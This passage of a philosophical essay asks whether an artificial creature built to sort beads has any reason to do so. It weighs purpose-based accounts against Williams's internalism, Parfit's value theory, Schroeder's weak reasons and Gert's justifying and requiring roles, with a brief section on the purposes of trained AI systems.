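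Korsgaard softens this by allowing degrees. Under Korsgaard's "constitution requirement", an object must meet the standard for its kind at least to some extent to belong to that kind, so a house with half a roof can still be a house, though less of one. Silverstein objects that the worse a thing is, the less the standard applies to it, so nothing can be fully a house and thoroughly bad at being one. This objection is a serious problem for Korsgaard, who wants to be able to criticise bad actions, but it helps the defender here. The less a creature is organised for sorting, the less of a bead sorter it is, and the less any purpose of bead sorters could bear on what it should do.

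The sorter's ability to sort beads does not show that it is organised for sorting. An axe in a shed is still an axe because it can chop, and one could argue that the sorter is a bead sorter for the same reason. But the same eyes and fingers would also let it thread needles or pick raisins out of a cake. More importantly, somebody else swings the axe, whereas the sorter decides what to do with its own hands. An account of how it works therefore has to include whatever leads it to do one thing rather than another, and nothing leads it to sort.

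Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, reads "function" in Aristotle as how a thing does what it does, not its purpose. Human beings do things by making rational choices. The sorter also chooses, so if we extend this account to it, it functions as it should when it thinks the matter over and goes to the window. We would have to know a lot more about its internal workings to say that sorting is part of its function.

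The defender can therefore avoid the objection by adopting Korsgaard's view, on which the engineer's plans help cause the way the creature works but don't determine what it is for. But anyone who claims that a designer's intentions are enough to give a creature reasons can't use this reply, because it removes the step from the intention to the purpose. It leaves only a claim about purposes that come from a creature's own organisation, which the bead sorter example doesn't test.

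### A purpose for the sorter and a purpose of its own

We can describe much of this disagreement without choosing a theory of function. The engineer had a purpose for the sorter, and the sorter has purposes of its own. Nahas traces this distinction to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, whereas an organism's own activity directs it towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. Kant added that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others.

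Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, distinguishes several steps between the knife and us. Rust is bad for a car because it stops the car from working, but in another sense it isn't bad for the car, which exists to serve us and whose function "rests outside of itself". A plant's function is to maintain itself, so what is bad for a plant is bad for the plant's own sake. An animal also experiences what is good for it and pursues it. The sorter's function of sorting beads is like the car's, but its relation to the weather is like an animal's relation to what is good for it.

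The schema counts any fact that helps explain why an act would serve a thing's purpose as a reason for the act, wherever the purpose comes from. It has to allow purposes from outside if it is to cover smoke detectors. But if an outside purpose is enough, too many people can supply one. As Artiga states the intention theory, using a thing with an intention is enough to give it a purpose. So if a visitor uses the sorter to prop open a door, the sorter now has a reason to stay put. Likewise, a pickpocket who uses you to block a policeman's view has given you a reason to stand still. Hardly anyone will accept this. The defender can say that only a maker's intentions count, but then has to explain why making matters.

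Alternatively, the schema might require that the purpose be the thing's own. If a purpose is the sorter's own only when the sorter pursues it, then it is a desire in the broad sense. The sorter has no such desire to sort, so it still has no reason to sort on this account, but the account is now close to a desire-based theory. If a thing's own purposes are instead those that help maintain it, as with a plant, then sorting still isn't the sorter's own purpose, because it does nothing to keep the sorter going.

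Could functional organisation make sorting good for the sorter even though it doesn't care? Some defenders of the moral status of plants argue that functional organisation gives living things interests of their own. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses the worry that machines would then have interests too. If the sorter did have an interest in sorting, however, sorting would benefit it, and the task would no longer be morally neutral. (Korsgaard, for one, doesn't think that even an animal's natural good is normative in itself. On the Kantian view in *Fellow Creatures*, it becomes so when we value ourselves as ends.)

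### What trained AI systems are for

Unlike the sorter, a real artificial agent may not have a single engineer with a single plan. A language model's developers, for example, first train it to predict text and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. A bus company installs it to tell passengers about timetables, and a passenger asks it for a limerick. The developers, the company and the passenger each have a different aim for it.

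Several writers agree that any purposes such systems have come from humans. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), every machine-learning system consists of layers of human intentions, and training always starts from an objective that a human has defined. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows that a system may set its own goals but argues that these are sub-goals of the ones its designers chose. Popa's example is a mental health app that overestimates a user's risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Overestimating the risk makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help.

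*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives users a larger role. On this view, AI systems are "allotelic", meaning that any goals they form are subordinate to a goal somebody else gives them, and users' demands are the selective pressure that shapes them. The selection theory and the users' aims then give the same purpose, at least for the technology as a whole, though not necessarily for a single use such as one passenger's limerick.

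Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also treats the ends of AI systems as imposed from outside, through design, training and deployment. Because such systems have many levels, people may impose different ends at different levels, and these can agree, conflict or partly overlap. A purpose-based account can accommodate such conflicts, since reasons often conflict, but "do what you are for" may give no guidance until somebody ranks the purposes. The designers' intentions may also be too vague to help. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tries to sort AI systems into kinds by the functions their designers intended, and concludes that such descriptions are too coarse to settle what a system is.

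*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from June 2026, directly addresses whether training history or human intention determines a system's functions. An influential approach explains what the internal states of AI models represent by what training selected those states to do. The abstract instead proposes "deployment functions", which a system has if agents design, deploy or use it to do something. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word.

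Engineers often don't know what the parts of a neural network do, and Hurshman concluded from this in 2024 that their intentions can't give those parts functions. The abstract gives the counterexample of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. On the proposed view, the minerals' function is to form the plates because that is how they contribute to what the Romans wanted. A part of a network can likewise have a function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for.

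The argument for preferring deployment functions to training history is that researchers who study the insides of models mostly want to know how a model does, or fails to do, the job people now use it for. This is a good argument for using deployment functions to explain models. It gives less support to any claim about reasons, since what we find useful to explain about a system may have little to do with what the system should do.

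The choice between the theories can still greatly change what the schema implies. Suppose a passenger asks the chatbot a question to which most people on the internet give the same wrong answer. The popularity of that answer is a reason for the chatbot to repeat it if its purpose is to predict text, but not if its purpose is to answer questions correctly.

How a system is trained also bears on whether it lacks the desire to pursue its purpose. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some kinds of training give a system a goal and others give it only a function. AlexNet learned to classify images by supervised learning. It assigned each picture to one of 1,000 categories, received the correct label and adjusted itself, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. Butlin says that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal. DQN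 learned to play Atari games using only the screen and the changing score. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and its actions affect what it encounters next.

After each move, DQN shifted its estimate of the move's value, Q(s, a), towards R + γQ(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move available next. Over many games, this raised its estimates for the earlier moves that had made a high score possible, including moves that scored nothing at the time. DQN therefore came to make moves because of what they led to, and according to Butlin, this makes such a system an agent with goals.

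If Butlin is right, an engineer who trains a bead sorter by rewarding it for sorted trays is likely to produce something that has sorting as a goal, and so has a desire in the broad sense. An engineer who uses supervised learning may produce something that is for sorting but doesn't want to sort, but it won't be an agent. The closest real case to the bead sorter is probably a system that learned the wrong goal in training. Fourie describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps the abilities it acquired in training but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded.

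If a lamp comes on in the workshop whenever the sorter finishes a tray, the sorter may come to care about the lamp. It will then ignore the beads in a room where the lamp is already on. Its trainers rewarded it for sorting, but every rewarded act also lit the lamp, so its record of success fits both purposes equally well. To say that it is for sorting beads and not for lighting lamps, we may have to rely on what the engineer intended.

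## What the absence of desire does and does not show

Even if sorting beads really is the sorter's purpose, it still seems to have no reason to sort them. This could be because it doesn't want to or because nothing good would come of it. Both are true of the sorter, so the example alone doesn't show which of them people are reacting to. The difference matters because only the first explanation needs internalism about reasons, the view that an agent has a reason to act only if the act is suitably connected to the agent's own desires. An objection that relies on the first explanation will therefore persuade only internalists.

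### Owen Wingrave and the argument for internalism

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and the family's pride depends on his becoming one too. Owen hates everything about military life. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) uses the story to ask what the family could mean by saying that there is a reason for Owen to join anyway.

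When Owen Wingrave's family say he has a reason to join the army, they might mean that joining would serve something he already cares about. Williams calls this an internal reason. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things among what an agent cares about, as well as ordinary desires, and calls all of these together the agent's motivational set. Owen could have an internal reason without knowing it, if deliberation would reveal it to him. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, fitting several aims together, working out what would make for an entertaining evening, and vividly imagining what something would be like. If none of this would lead Owen from what he cares about now to joining the army, he has no internal reason to join. His family would still say he has a reason, because they mean that he has one regardless of what he wants, which would be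 an external reason.

Williams thought that claims about external reasons are never true, at least when people really mean them that way. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If something is a reason for an agent to act, the agent could act for that reason, and the reason would then help explain the action.
2. Only something that motivates an agent can explain what the agent intentionally does.
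3. An external reason would exist whatever motivated the agent, so its existence can't explain the action by itself. The agent would have to come to believe in the reason, and so acquire a new motive.
4. If the belief is true, the agent must be able to acquire this motive by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from motives that the agent already has. If it could lead from them to the new motive, the reason was internal all along. If it couldn't, the agent has no way of reaching the new motive by deliberating.
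6. So there are no external reasons.

Step 4 excludes other ways of changing Owen's mind. A rousing speech about military honour might make him want to enlist and believe that he had a reason to, but this wouldn't show that the belief was true. The family are right only if Owen would change his mind by thinking about the matter properly. Williams saw no way for that to happen when nothing Owen cares about supports joining the army.

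The sorter is in much the same position as Owen Wingrave, especially if it is the last of a long line of sorters. The engineer meant it to sort beads, as Owen's family meant him to join the army. It would presumably start sorting if somebody convinced it that its purpose gave it a reason to. But no deliberation, as Williams understands it, would lead from its interest in the weather, or from anything else it cares about, to sorting the beads.

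The cases differ in two ways. First, Owen has strong desires that lead elsewhere, so he might have some reason to enlist and much better reasons not to. The sorter has no desires that conflict with sorting, which makes it easier to see whether it has any reason to sort. Second, Owen's refusal will hurt his family, whereas the engineer won't notice what the sorter does. So someone who thinks the family's feelings give Owen a reason can still deny that the sorter has one.

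Step 1 is controversial. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, discusses Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates them when they don't surprise him. If a party is waiting for Nate in the living room, there is a reason for him to go in. But he apparently can't act for this reason, because finding out about the party would spoil it. Sinclair replies that Nate could act for the reason without knowing what it is, for example if a trusted friend who knows about the party told him only that he has a reason to go in.

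This dispute does little to support the purpose-based account. The sorter already knows what it is for and what colour each bead is, and this knowledge doesn't spoil anything. A trusted friend could tell it that it has a reason to sort, but the friend's word wouldn't make that true.

### The cost of relying on internalism

*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009) sets out the form of Williams's argument that most commentators discuss. On this version, a fact is a reason for you to do something only if believing it can motivate you to do it, and the belief can motivate you only if something in your motivational set could make it do so. With an external reason, nothing in the set could do this, so there are no external reasons.

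The problem is that "can" is ambiguous. If it means "would, if you were ideally rational", many philosophers regard the first premise as obviously true, but the second is doubtful, since an ideally rational version of you might have concerns that you lack. If it means "could, starting from the motives you have", the second premise is more plausible, but the first is close to internalism itself. Many critics have therefore accused Williams of begging the question about what rationality involves.

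A defender of the purpose-based account can make the same accusation. Perhaps a fully rational creature would care about the purpose it was made for, in which case the sorter's indifference is a fault in the sorter and isn't evidence about its reasons. That isn't very plausible, but an objector who relies on internalism has no independent argument against it.

Finlay believes that Williams had a better argument than the one his critics attack. On this reading, when you think a fact is a reason for you to do something, you think it explains why you would do it if you deliberated soundly. No fact about the beads could explain why the sorter would sort them if it deliberated soundly, because nothing in its psychology would make such a fact motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the argument's weakest point as its account of what a reason explains. A reason might instead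 explain why an act would be good or, according to the purpose-based schema, why it would serve a purpose. Defenders of the schema will therefore reject Williams's starting point, and the example of the sorter gives them no new grounds for accepting it.

Internalists also have to explain why reasons for action differ from reasons for belief. When the sorter sees a crimson bead, it has a reason to believe that the bead is crimson, even if it doesn't care about the colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some internalists reply that belief aims at truth, whereas action aims at satisfying desires. Others say that reasons for belief also depend on desires, such as a desire for knowledge.

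The most serious difficulty concerns morality. Suppose a visitor to the workshop is choking on a bead, and the sorter could easily fetch help. It doesn't care about the visitor, and no amount of thought would make it care. If its lack of desire is enough to show that it has no reason to sort, it is also enough to show that it has no reason to fetch help. Most people who think the sorter can ignore the beads will not accept this, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on internalism.

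The general problem is a conflict between three claims:

- You have a reason to do something only if it would serve one of your desires.
- If it is wrong for you to do something, you have a reason not to do it.
- Some acts are wrong for everyone, whatever they want.

Suppose none of Hitler's desires counted against ordering genocide. Someone who accepts the first claim must then say either that it wasn't wrong for him to order it or that it was wrong but he had no reason not to. Williams could still call such a person cruel, or say that things would be better if they cared about others. But he thought it was a bluff to accuse them of ignoring a reason unconnected to anything they care about.

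Milder forms of internalism avoid this result. On Korsgaard's version, reasons must be able to motivate us insofar as we are rational, but being rational involves more than pursuing what we want. Moral reasons can therefore apply to people who don't now care about morality. But the sorter's indifference to the beads then proves much less, because we would first have to show that being rational doesn't involve caring about one's purpose.

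### Parfit on agony and indifference

Parfit argues against desire-based theories of reasons partly by example. Suppose you prefer agony tomorrow to mild pain now, and you know the facts and would still prefer this after thinking about them. Tomorrow you will desperately want the agony to stop, but the theories Parfit criticises don't count future desires, so they imply that you have no reason to choose the mild pain. They also imply that a smoker who doesn't care about her further future, and wouldn't care after informed deliberation, has no reason to stop smoking. Parfit thinks both conclusions are false, because the difference between mild pain and agony is itself a reason to choose the mild pain.

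Parfit also argues more generally that desire-based theories are "built on sand". Hume describes a man who exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. On a value-based theory, this series ends with something the man has a reason to want for its own sake. On a desire-based theory, it ends with a desire that he has no reason to have, and Parfit thinks such a desire can't give him a reason to do anything.

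A desire-based theorist can reply that we find it hard to imagine these people as Parfit describes them. Williams discusses someone who needs medicine but denies any interest in being healthy. If we still say that he has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that he must want to be well at some level. Finlay, in *Responding to Normativity*, suggests that mature deliberators acquire a disposition to want not to bring suffering on themselves. If nearly everyone has this disposition, we may be assuming that the person who chooses agony has it too. This might explain our reaction, but Parfit can ask us to check that we are imagining someone who really lacks the desire. Anyone who does this and still thinks that the agony counts against the choice has good grounds to reject the reply.

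Finlay also argues for a link between reasons and desires. On this argument, every response to a reason is voluntary, and desire is among the causes of all voluntary behaviour, so desire is among the causes of every response to a reason. Finlay acknowledges a significant gap between this conclusion and the claim that reasons themselves depend on desires. If the sorter ever sorted beads for a reason, the argument would imply that it had a desire by then, but not that there had been no reason before the desire arose.

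Parfit's case is useful here even to someone who isn't sure he is right about all desires. The person who chooses agony and the sorter that ignores its beads both lack a desire, but only the person seems to be ignoring a reason. The obvious difference is that agony is bad and a tray of mixed beads is not.

### The objection without internalism

An externalist can therefore accept that the sorter has no reason to sort. According to value-based theories like Parfit's, the sorter has a reason to help the choking visitor regardless of its own desires, but no reason to do a morally neutral task like sorting.

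The objector would beg the question by assuming that only what is worthwhile can give us reasons, just as assuming internalism would. It is better to begin with the judgment that nothing favours sorting the beads, and then offer the lack of value as the best explanation of it. Unlike the missing desire, the lack of value also explains why the bead sorter differs from the creature that sorts pills for patients, which seems to have a reason to sort even if it has no desire to.

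A defender might reply that sorting is worthwhile because it respects the sorter's purpose. Parfit allows that acts can be worth doing because they respect a value, even if they don't promote anything, such as showing loyalty to a dead friend. But in that example there is someone to be loyal to. The engineer has no stake in the beads and has asked for nothing, so it is hard to see what the sorter would be respecting except the fact that somebody once had a plan for it. The defender would need to explain why that fact deserves respect.

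The objection is stronger in this form because it doesn't deny anyone's moral reasons or require us to settle a long dispute about desire. Internalists can accept it, since they already agree that the sorter has no reason to sort, but their agreement adds little support because it follows from a theory that the defender rejects. The objector still has to rely on a judgment about the case, but people on both sides of the dispute about internalism can share that judgment.

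### Whether adding a desire would help

We can also test the two explanations by giving the sorter a desire and changing nothing else. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He didn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that someone in this state acts intentionally and not by mere reflex, since he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave him any reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so had no drawback for him.

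The state is a desire in the broad sense, because it disposes the man towards an end. Suppose the engineer installs a similar state in the sorter, which now reaches for every mixed tray it sees. If the sorter asks why it should sort the beads, "because you keep reaching for the trays" seems no better an answer than "because the engineer built you to".

Philosophers disagree about what the radio man is missing. Quinn thought he needed to see something good in turning on the radios. Smithies and Weiss think he needs to feel attracted to it. They argue that you have a reason to do something only if reflection would make it rational for you to believe you have one. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing in favour of what he is doing, and he knows about his disposition only from watching himself. Someone who felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake could discover this feeling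 by introspection, and the feeling would present the act in a positive light.

On this view, a sorter that felt drawn to sorting would have some reason to sort, even if there was no value in it. Smithies and Weiss give a similar verdict about Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They think that he has a reason to drink it, though knowing that it would make him sick gives him a much stronger reason not to. (Schroeder likewise warns against relying too heavily on the judgment that someone has no reason at all.)

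But Smithies and Weiss are concerned with what it is rational to do given the information you have. They argue partly that feeling attracted to something gives you a reason to believe it has value. The sorter knows sorted beads are useless, so it has good grounds to distrust the feeling. And even if the feeling made sorting rational, it wouldn't follow that anything outside the sorter's mind counted in favour of sorting.

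In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. On Rawls's theory, counting grass is good for this man, and most people would probably agree that he has a reason to do it. But he enjoys counting, and the enjoyment benefits him, so he is like a sorter that would enjoy sorting.

To isolate the desire, we have to imagine a grass counter who gets no pleasure from counting and sees nothing good in it, but wants to do it anyway. The more carefully we remove the pleasure, the more he resembles the radio man. If he has made counting the project of his life, some people will still think that this commitment gives him a reason, though Parfit would disagree. The example doesn't settle that dispute, but it suggests that a desire has to involve more than a tendency to act to give anyone a reason.

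The following table compares the cases. The last column gives the judgments that the examples seem to invite, not survey results.

| Case | Does the agent want to do it? | Would any good come of it? | Does there seem to be a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter sorting beads | No | No | No |
| The sorter helping the choking visitor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing mild pain now over agony tomorrow | No | Yes | Yes |
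| Quinn's man turning on radios | Only in the sense that he has an urge | No | No |
| Rawls's man counting grass | Yes | Yes, his enjoyment | Yes |

These judgments fit the value explanation better than the desire explanation, but they don't refute internalism. Internalists say that a reason requires a desire, not that any desire is enough to provide one, so they can agree with Quinn about the radios. The radio case shows only that the missing desire doesn't fully explain why the sorter has no reason. The choking visitor is a more serious problem for internalists, because in that case the sorter seems to have a reason without any desire.

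### Smith on what an ideal agent would want

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, tries to combine the two approaches by explaining an agent's reasons in terms of the desires an ideal version of that agent would have. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that all ideal reasoners would end up wanting the same things. Smith now thinks this argument failed because it gave no independent way to tell which reasoners were starting from credible premises.

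The new argument starts from the kind "agent". Like Thomson's toasters, agents can be better or worse by a standard that comes from the kind itself. Agents have desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if their circumstances were different.

Smith then compares two accounts of these ideal agents. On the Humean account, your ideal counterpart has the desires you would have if yours were coherent and unified, knows all the means to its ends, and has the capacity for self-control. But its success is fragile, because acting on today's desires may frustrate the ones it will have next year, and other agents may get in its way. We could stipulate that everyone's desires happen to fit together, but a Humean can't criticise an agent whose desires don't fit.

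Smith's anti-Humean account gives every ideal agent two further desires. One is what Smith calls a desire that everyone be helped, meaning that all agents have the capacities to satisfy their desires and to learn how to do so. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, so long as that person isn't interfering with others. An agent who lacks either desire is open to criticism, and ideal agents live among others who have them too. Smith argues that these agents would be more robust than the Humean's ideal agents in doing what they have most reason to do. If so, everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever they want, while all other reasons depend on what the particular agent wants.

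On this account, the sorter has a reason to fetch help for the choking visitor, who will lose all their capacities if nobody comes. It has no such reason to sort the beads, because leaving them unsorted doesn't interfere with anyone or deprive anyone of the capacity to pursue what they want. This would presumably be true even if the engineer still badly wanted a sorted tray, since "helping" in Smith's sense means securing people's capacities, not granting their wishes.

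A defender of the purpose-based account might add a third desire to Smith's list, a desire to do what one is for. To pass Smith's test, this desire would have to make ideal agents more robust, but it seems more likely to make them less so. Suppose a second engineer builds a creature to mix up beads. If both creatures wanted to fulfil their purposes, each would keep undoing the other's work.

Smith's argument is incomplete, because Smith leaves the weights of the various reasons vague and postpones arguing that this is the best conception of an ideal agent. The argument may also face the problem that Singh raised for constitutivists, since someone could accept that ideal agents want to help others and still ask why that standard has authority over them. If Smith can't answer this, the sorter's reason to help the visitor is in doubt. But that doubt wouldn't give the sorter a reason to sort,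 because on Smith's account such a reason could come only from its own desires.

Smith therefore gives desire a larger role than Parfit does. On Smith's account, if the sorter came to want sorting for its own sake, and this desire survived reflection, the sorter would have a reason to sort beads even if nobody else had any use for the result. The radio man's urge might not be enough, since Smith takes a desire of this kind to involve being disposed to feel pleased as well as to act. But a sorter that liked the idea of a sorted tray wouldn't need any other justification for sorting, just as it doesn't need to justify its interest in the weather.

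## Whether the creature has a reason too weak to notice

The judgment that nothing favours sorting the beads might also be mistaken, because the bead sorter's purpose may give it a reason too slight for people to notice. Premise 2 of the objection is that the sorter has no reason at all, so even a very slight one would make the premise false and save the purpose-based account from the objection.

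This reply has a precedent in the debate about desires. Mark Schroeder (2007) defends the view that desires explain all our reasons, in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* and the book *Slaves of the Passions*. The view seems to give people far too many reasons. Schroeder imagines an Aunt Margaret who wants to recreate, on Mars, a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue. She would need a spacecraft to get there, so the theory implies she has a reason to start building one in her backyard. Most people would say she has no reason at all to do this, but Schroeder accepts that she has one and argues that we shouldn't trust that reaction.

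### Why a weak reason can sound like no reason

Schroeder's explanation is about what people convey when they talk about reasons. We mostly talk about reasons to decide what to do, so people who are told they have a reason to do something will assume it is worth thinking about. And since there is some tiny reason to do almost anything, it is hardly worth saying that there is a reason unless it is a good one. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. A listener who hears that there is a reason, but not what it is, will therefore assume that it is weighty. If the only reason is a very poor one, the claim will sound false even though it is true.

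If this is right, the claim should sound better as the speaker corrects these assumptions. Schroeder first says that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds absurd. It sounds slightly less absurd once he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. When he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you shouldn't even consider acting on it, the claim sounds somewhat more reasonable.

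A defender of the purpose-based account can try the same thing with the sorter. "There is a reason for you to sort those beads" sounds false. It may sound a little better if we add that the reason is the purpose the engineer built the sorter for, and better still if we admit that it is a very poor reason. But this would show only that people tend to reject such claims whether or not they are true, so the defender still needs grounds for thinking this one is true.

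In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), Schroeder says that these unintuitive reasons are tolerable if they have negligible weight and are the kind of thing that would be a reason for the act if anything were. The sorter's purpose arguably passes this test, since it is the first thing anyone would mention as a reason for it to sort. But iron has the further advantage of being a good reason to eat spinach. It is harder to find a case where a purpose is clearly a reason by itself, since even when the creature sorts pills, the patients also give it a reason to sort them.

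The main criticism of Schroeder's argument is that it commits him to too many implausible reasons. He replies that these reasons are too weak to notice, which he calls a kind of bullet-biting. He reports that two critics, Shafer-Landau and McPherson, think he goes too far, especially in allowing uninformed desires to provide reasons, and he answers that the theory could easily be restricted to informed desires. But the critics' worry is more serious for purposes, because the reply about weak reasons could protect almost any theory. Someone who claimed that we all have a tiny reason to do whatever rhymes with our names could give the same reply.

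A second criticism concerns what makes a reason weak. Schroeder can't measure a reason's weight by the strength of the desire behind it, because Aunt Margaret may want her Martian scene more than anything else. He says instead that one reason is weightier than another when it is correct to give it more weight in deliberation, and he explains this correctness by further reasons. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that the formal version of this account threatens to leave no reason weightier than any other. The paper also argues that the weight a reason deserves in a particular deliberation can differ from its weight in general.

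A defender of the purpose-based account also has to explain why the sorter's reason is so weak. Sorting beads is the sorter's only purpose, and sorting the whole tray would serve it perfectly. The natural explanation is that the beads don't matter. But if the importance of a task determines the weight of the reason, a task with no importance should give a reason no weight. The defender could reply that every purpose has a small fixed weight, which the value of the task increases, but would then have to explain where the fixed weight comes from.

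### What happens when nothing else is at stake

A reason to eat your car is easy to overlook because there are much better reasons not to. The sorter has no such reasons against sorting. Schroeder's test for very weak reasons closely resembles the bead sorter example. Suppose you want to drive home by six and can take either of two equally pretty routes. One is certain to make you late, and the other gives you a one per cent chance of being on time. You have some reason to take the second route, because it is the better choice when everything else is equal. If the sorter's purpose gives it even a tiny reason to sort, sorting should likewise be the better choice when everything else is equal.

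Suppose the sorter's purpose gives sorting a weight of 1, while idling has a weight of 0. Sorting takes no effort and never becomes boring. It is too dark to watch the weather, and there is nothing else the sorter wants to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a standard rule. An act is permissible just when no alternative has weightier reasons for it, and it is required when it is the only permissible option. The reasons for sorting have a weight of 1 and those for idling have a weight of 0, so the sorter has to sort. If somebody mixes up the beads whenever it finishes, it has to keep sorting them forever. Making the reason weaker doesn't remove this requirement, since a weight of 0.001 is still more than 0.

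The sorter wrongs nobody by idling, so this isn't a moral requirement. But the sorter would still be making a mistake about what to do, and that is hard to believe. If a friend spent an evening doing nothing, you wouldn't think they had made a mistake unless there was something worth doing.

If the sorter also has a wish to rest, with a weight of 2, resting outweighs sorting, and by this rule the sorter ought to stop. If the wish had a weight of 1, the two options would tie and the sorter could do either. A reason with a weight of 1 would therefore rarely affect what an agent with many competing reasons ought to do, but it is decisive when nothing competes with it. That makes the reply harder to accept here than in Schroeder's cases.

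The result also applies when the sorter is doing something it enjoys. Suppose it likes listening to rain, which has a weight of 5, and can sort beads while it listens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that we should compare options that specify everything relevant about what the agent does. Listening while sorting then has a weight of 6 and listening while idling a weight of 5, so the sorter ought to sort whenever its eyes and hands are free.

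One could accept this and say that idling is a mistake, but one too small for anyone to care about. That is more than a claim about how people talk. We can ask whether sorting is even slightly better than idling, which makes clear that a tiny reason would be enough for a yes. The answer still seems to be no, and Schroeder's explanation gives us less cause to distrust that answer.

This question also helpfully avoids the phrase "a reason". Fogal, in *Reasons, Reason, and Context*, warns against relying heavily on what people will call a reason, because this depends on what else they have mentioned. If Billy loves dancing and there will be dancing at a party, you can cite either fact as a reason for him to go. But it would be odd to say that he has two reasons, since each fact supports going only in combination with the other. The same applies to the sorter's purpose and the colour of a bead.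 Citing both doesn't give the sorter two reasons, or show that together they provide any support for sorting.

Another possibility is that the purpose favours sorting over only some alternatives. A review of Justin Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons* gives the example of a headache, which is a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but not rather than knitting. Similarly, the sorter's purpose may be a reason to sort the beads rather than mix them up, but not rather than leave them alone. However, reading and knitting are both quiet, which is why the headache doesn't favour one over the other. Sorting serves the purpose and leaving the beads alone doesn't, so it is unclear why the purpose wouldn't favour sorting over both alternatives.

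(Some philosophers think that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A slightly higher salary may not settle the choice between careers in law and philosophy, for example. This doesn't help either, because there is nothing in favour of idling that could put it on a par with sorting.)

### Gert on justifying and requiring

A more promising reply is that a reason can support an act without making it a mistake to do something else. Gert (2004) argues in *Brute rationality* that reasons have two roles. In the justifying role, a reason makes it rationally permissible to do something that would otherwise be irrational. In the requiring role, it makes it irrational not to do something. A reason can be much stronger in one role than the other.

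*Normativity of Reasons* (Suikkanen 2004) describes Gert's main example. You could save 40 children from hunger and disease by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone, and it would be rational to risk your life to do it. Suppose instead that you could have the same chance of saving 40 children by giving $200 to charity. Many people would call you selfish if you kept the money, but Gert thinks they wouldn't usually call you irrational. So the children's needs can justify risking your life even though they don't require you to give up $200.

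This is hard to explain if each reason has only one weight. If saving the children is roughly as important as avoiding the risk to your life, and also roughly as important as keeping $200, this suggests that keeping $200 is roughly as important as avoiding the risk to your life, which is absurd. Gert's paper *Requiring and justifying* uses such examples to argue that reasons have two separate strengths.

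Suikkanen objects that other people's needs can require us to act. If someone could save a drowning person just by throwing a rope and refused, we would suspect something was wrong with their mind, not just think them selfish. Gert can reply that such reasons have some requiring strength, but much less than their justifying strength. The purpose-based account can't make the same reply, because if the sorter's purpose has any requiring strength, the sorter has to sort whenever nothing else is at stake. The account avoids this result only if the purpose has no requiring strength at all.

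Suppose the purpose has a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 0. On the revised rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a requiring weight greater than the act's justifying weight. Neither sorting nor idling has any requiring weight, so the sorter may do either. The defender wanted this result, but the sorter would also be free to do either if its purpose gave it no reason at all.

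To see whether the purpose justifies anything, we need a case with a reason against sorting. Suppose that sorting makes the sorter's fingers ache, and that avoiding the ache has a weight of 1 in both roles. If the purpose gives no reason, sorting is irrational. If the purpose has a justifying weight of 1, sorting is permissible despite the ache. The table compares the three views, and assumes that the wish to rest and the enjoyment of rain also have equal weights in both roles.

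| Case | Purpose has a single weight of 1 | Purpose justifies with a weight of 1 but does not require | Purpose gives no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else is at stake | Must sort | May sort or idle | May sort or idle |
| The sorter can listen to rain while sorting | Must listen and sort | Must listen, may sort or not | Must listen, may sort or not |
| The sorter has a wish to rest, with a weight of 2 | Must rest | Must rest | Must rest |
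| Sorting makes its fingers ache, with a weight of 1 | May sort or stop | May sort or stop | Must stop |

The last two views differ only about the case in which the sorter's fingers ache. It doesn't seem rational for the sorter to put up with the pain merely because somebody built it to sort beads that nobody wants. Someone who smuggles medicine to children can cite the children as the reason the danger is worth it, but the sorter can cite only the engineer's plan.

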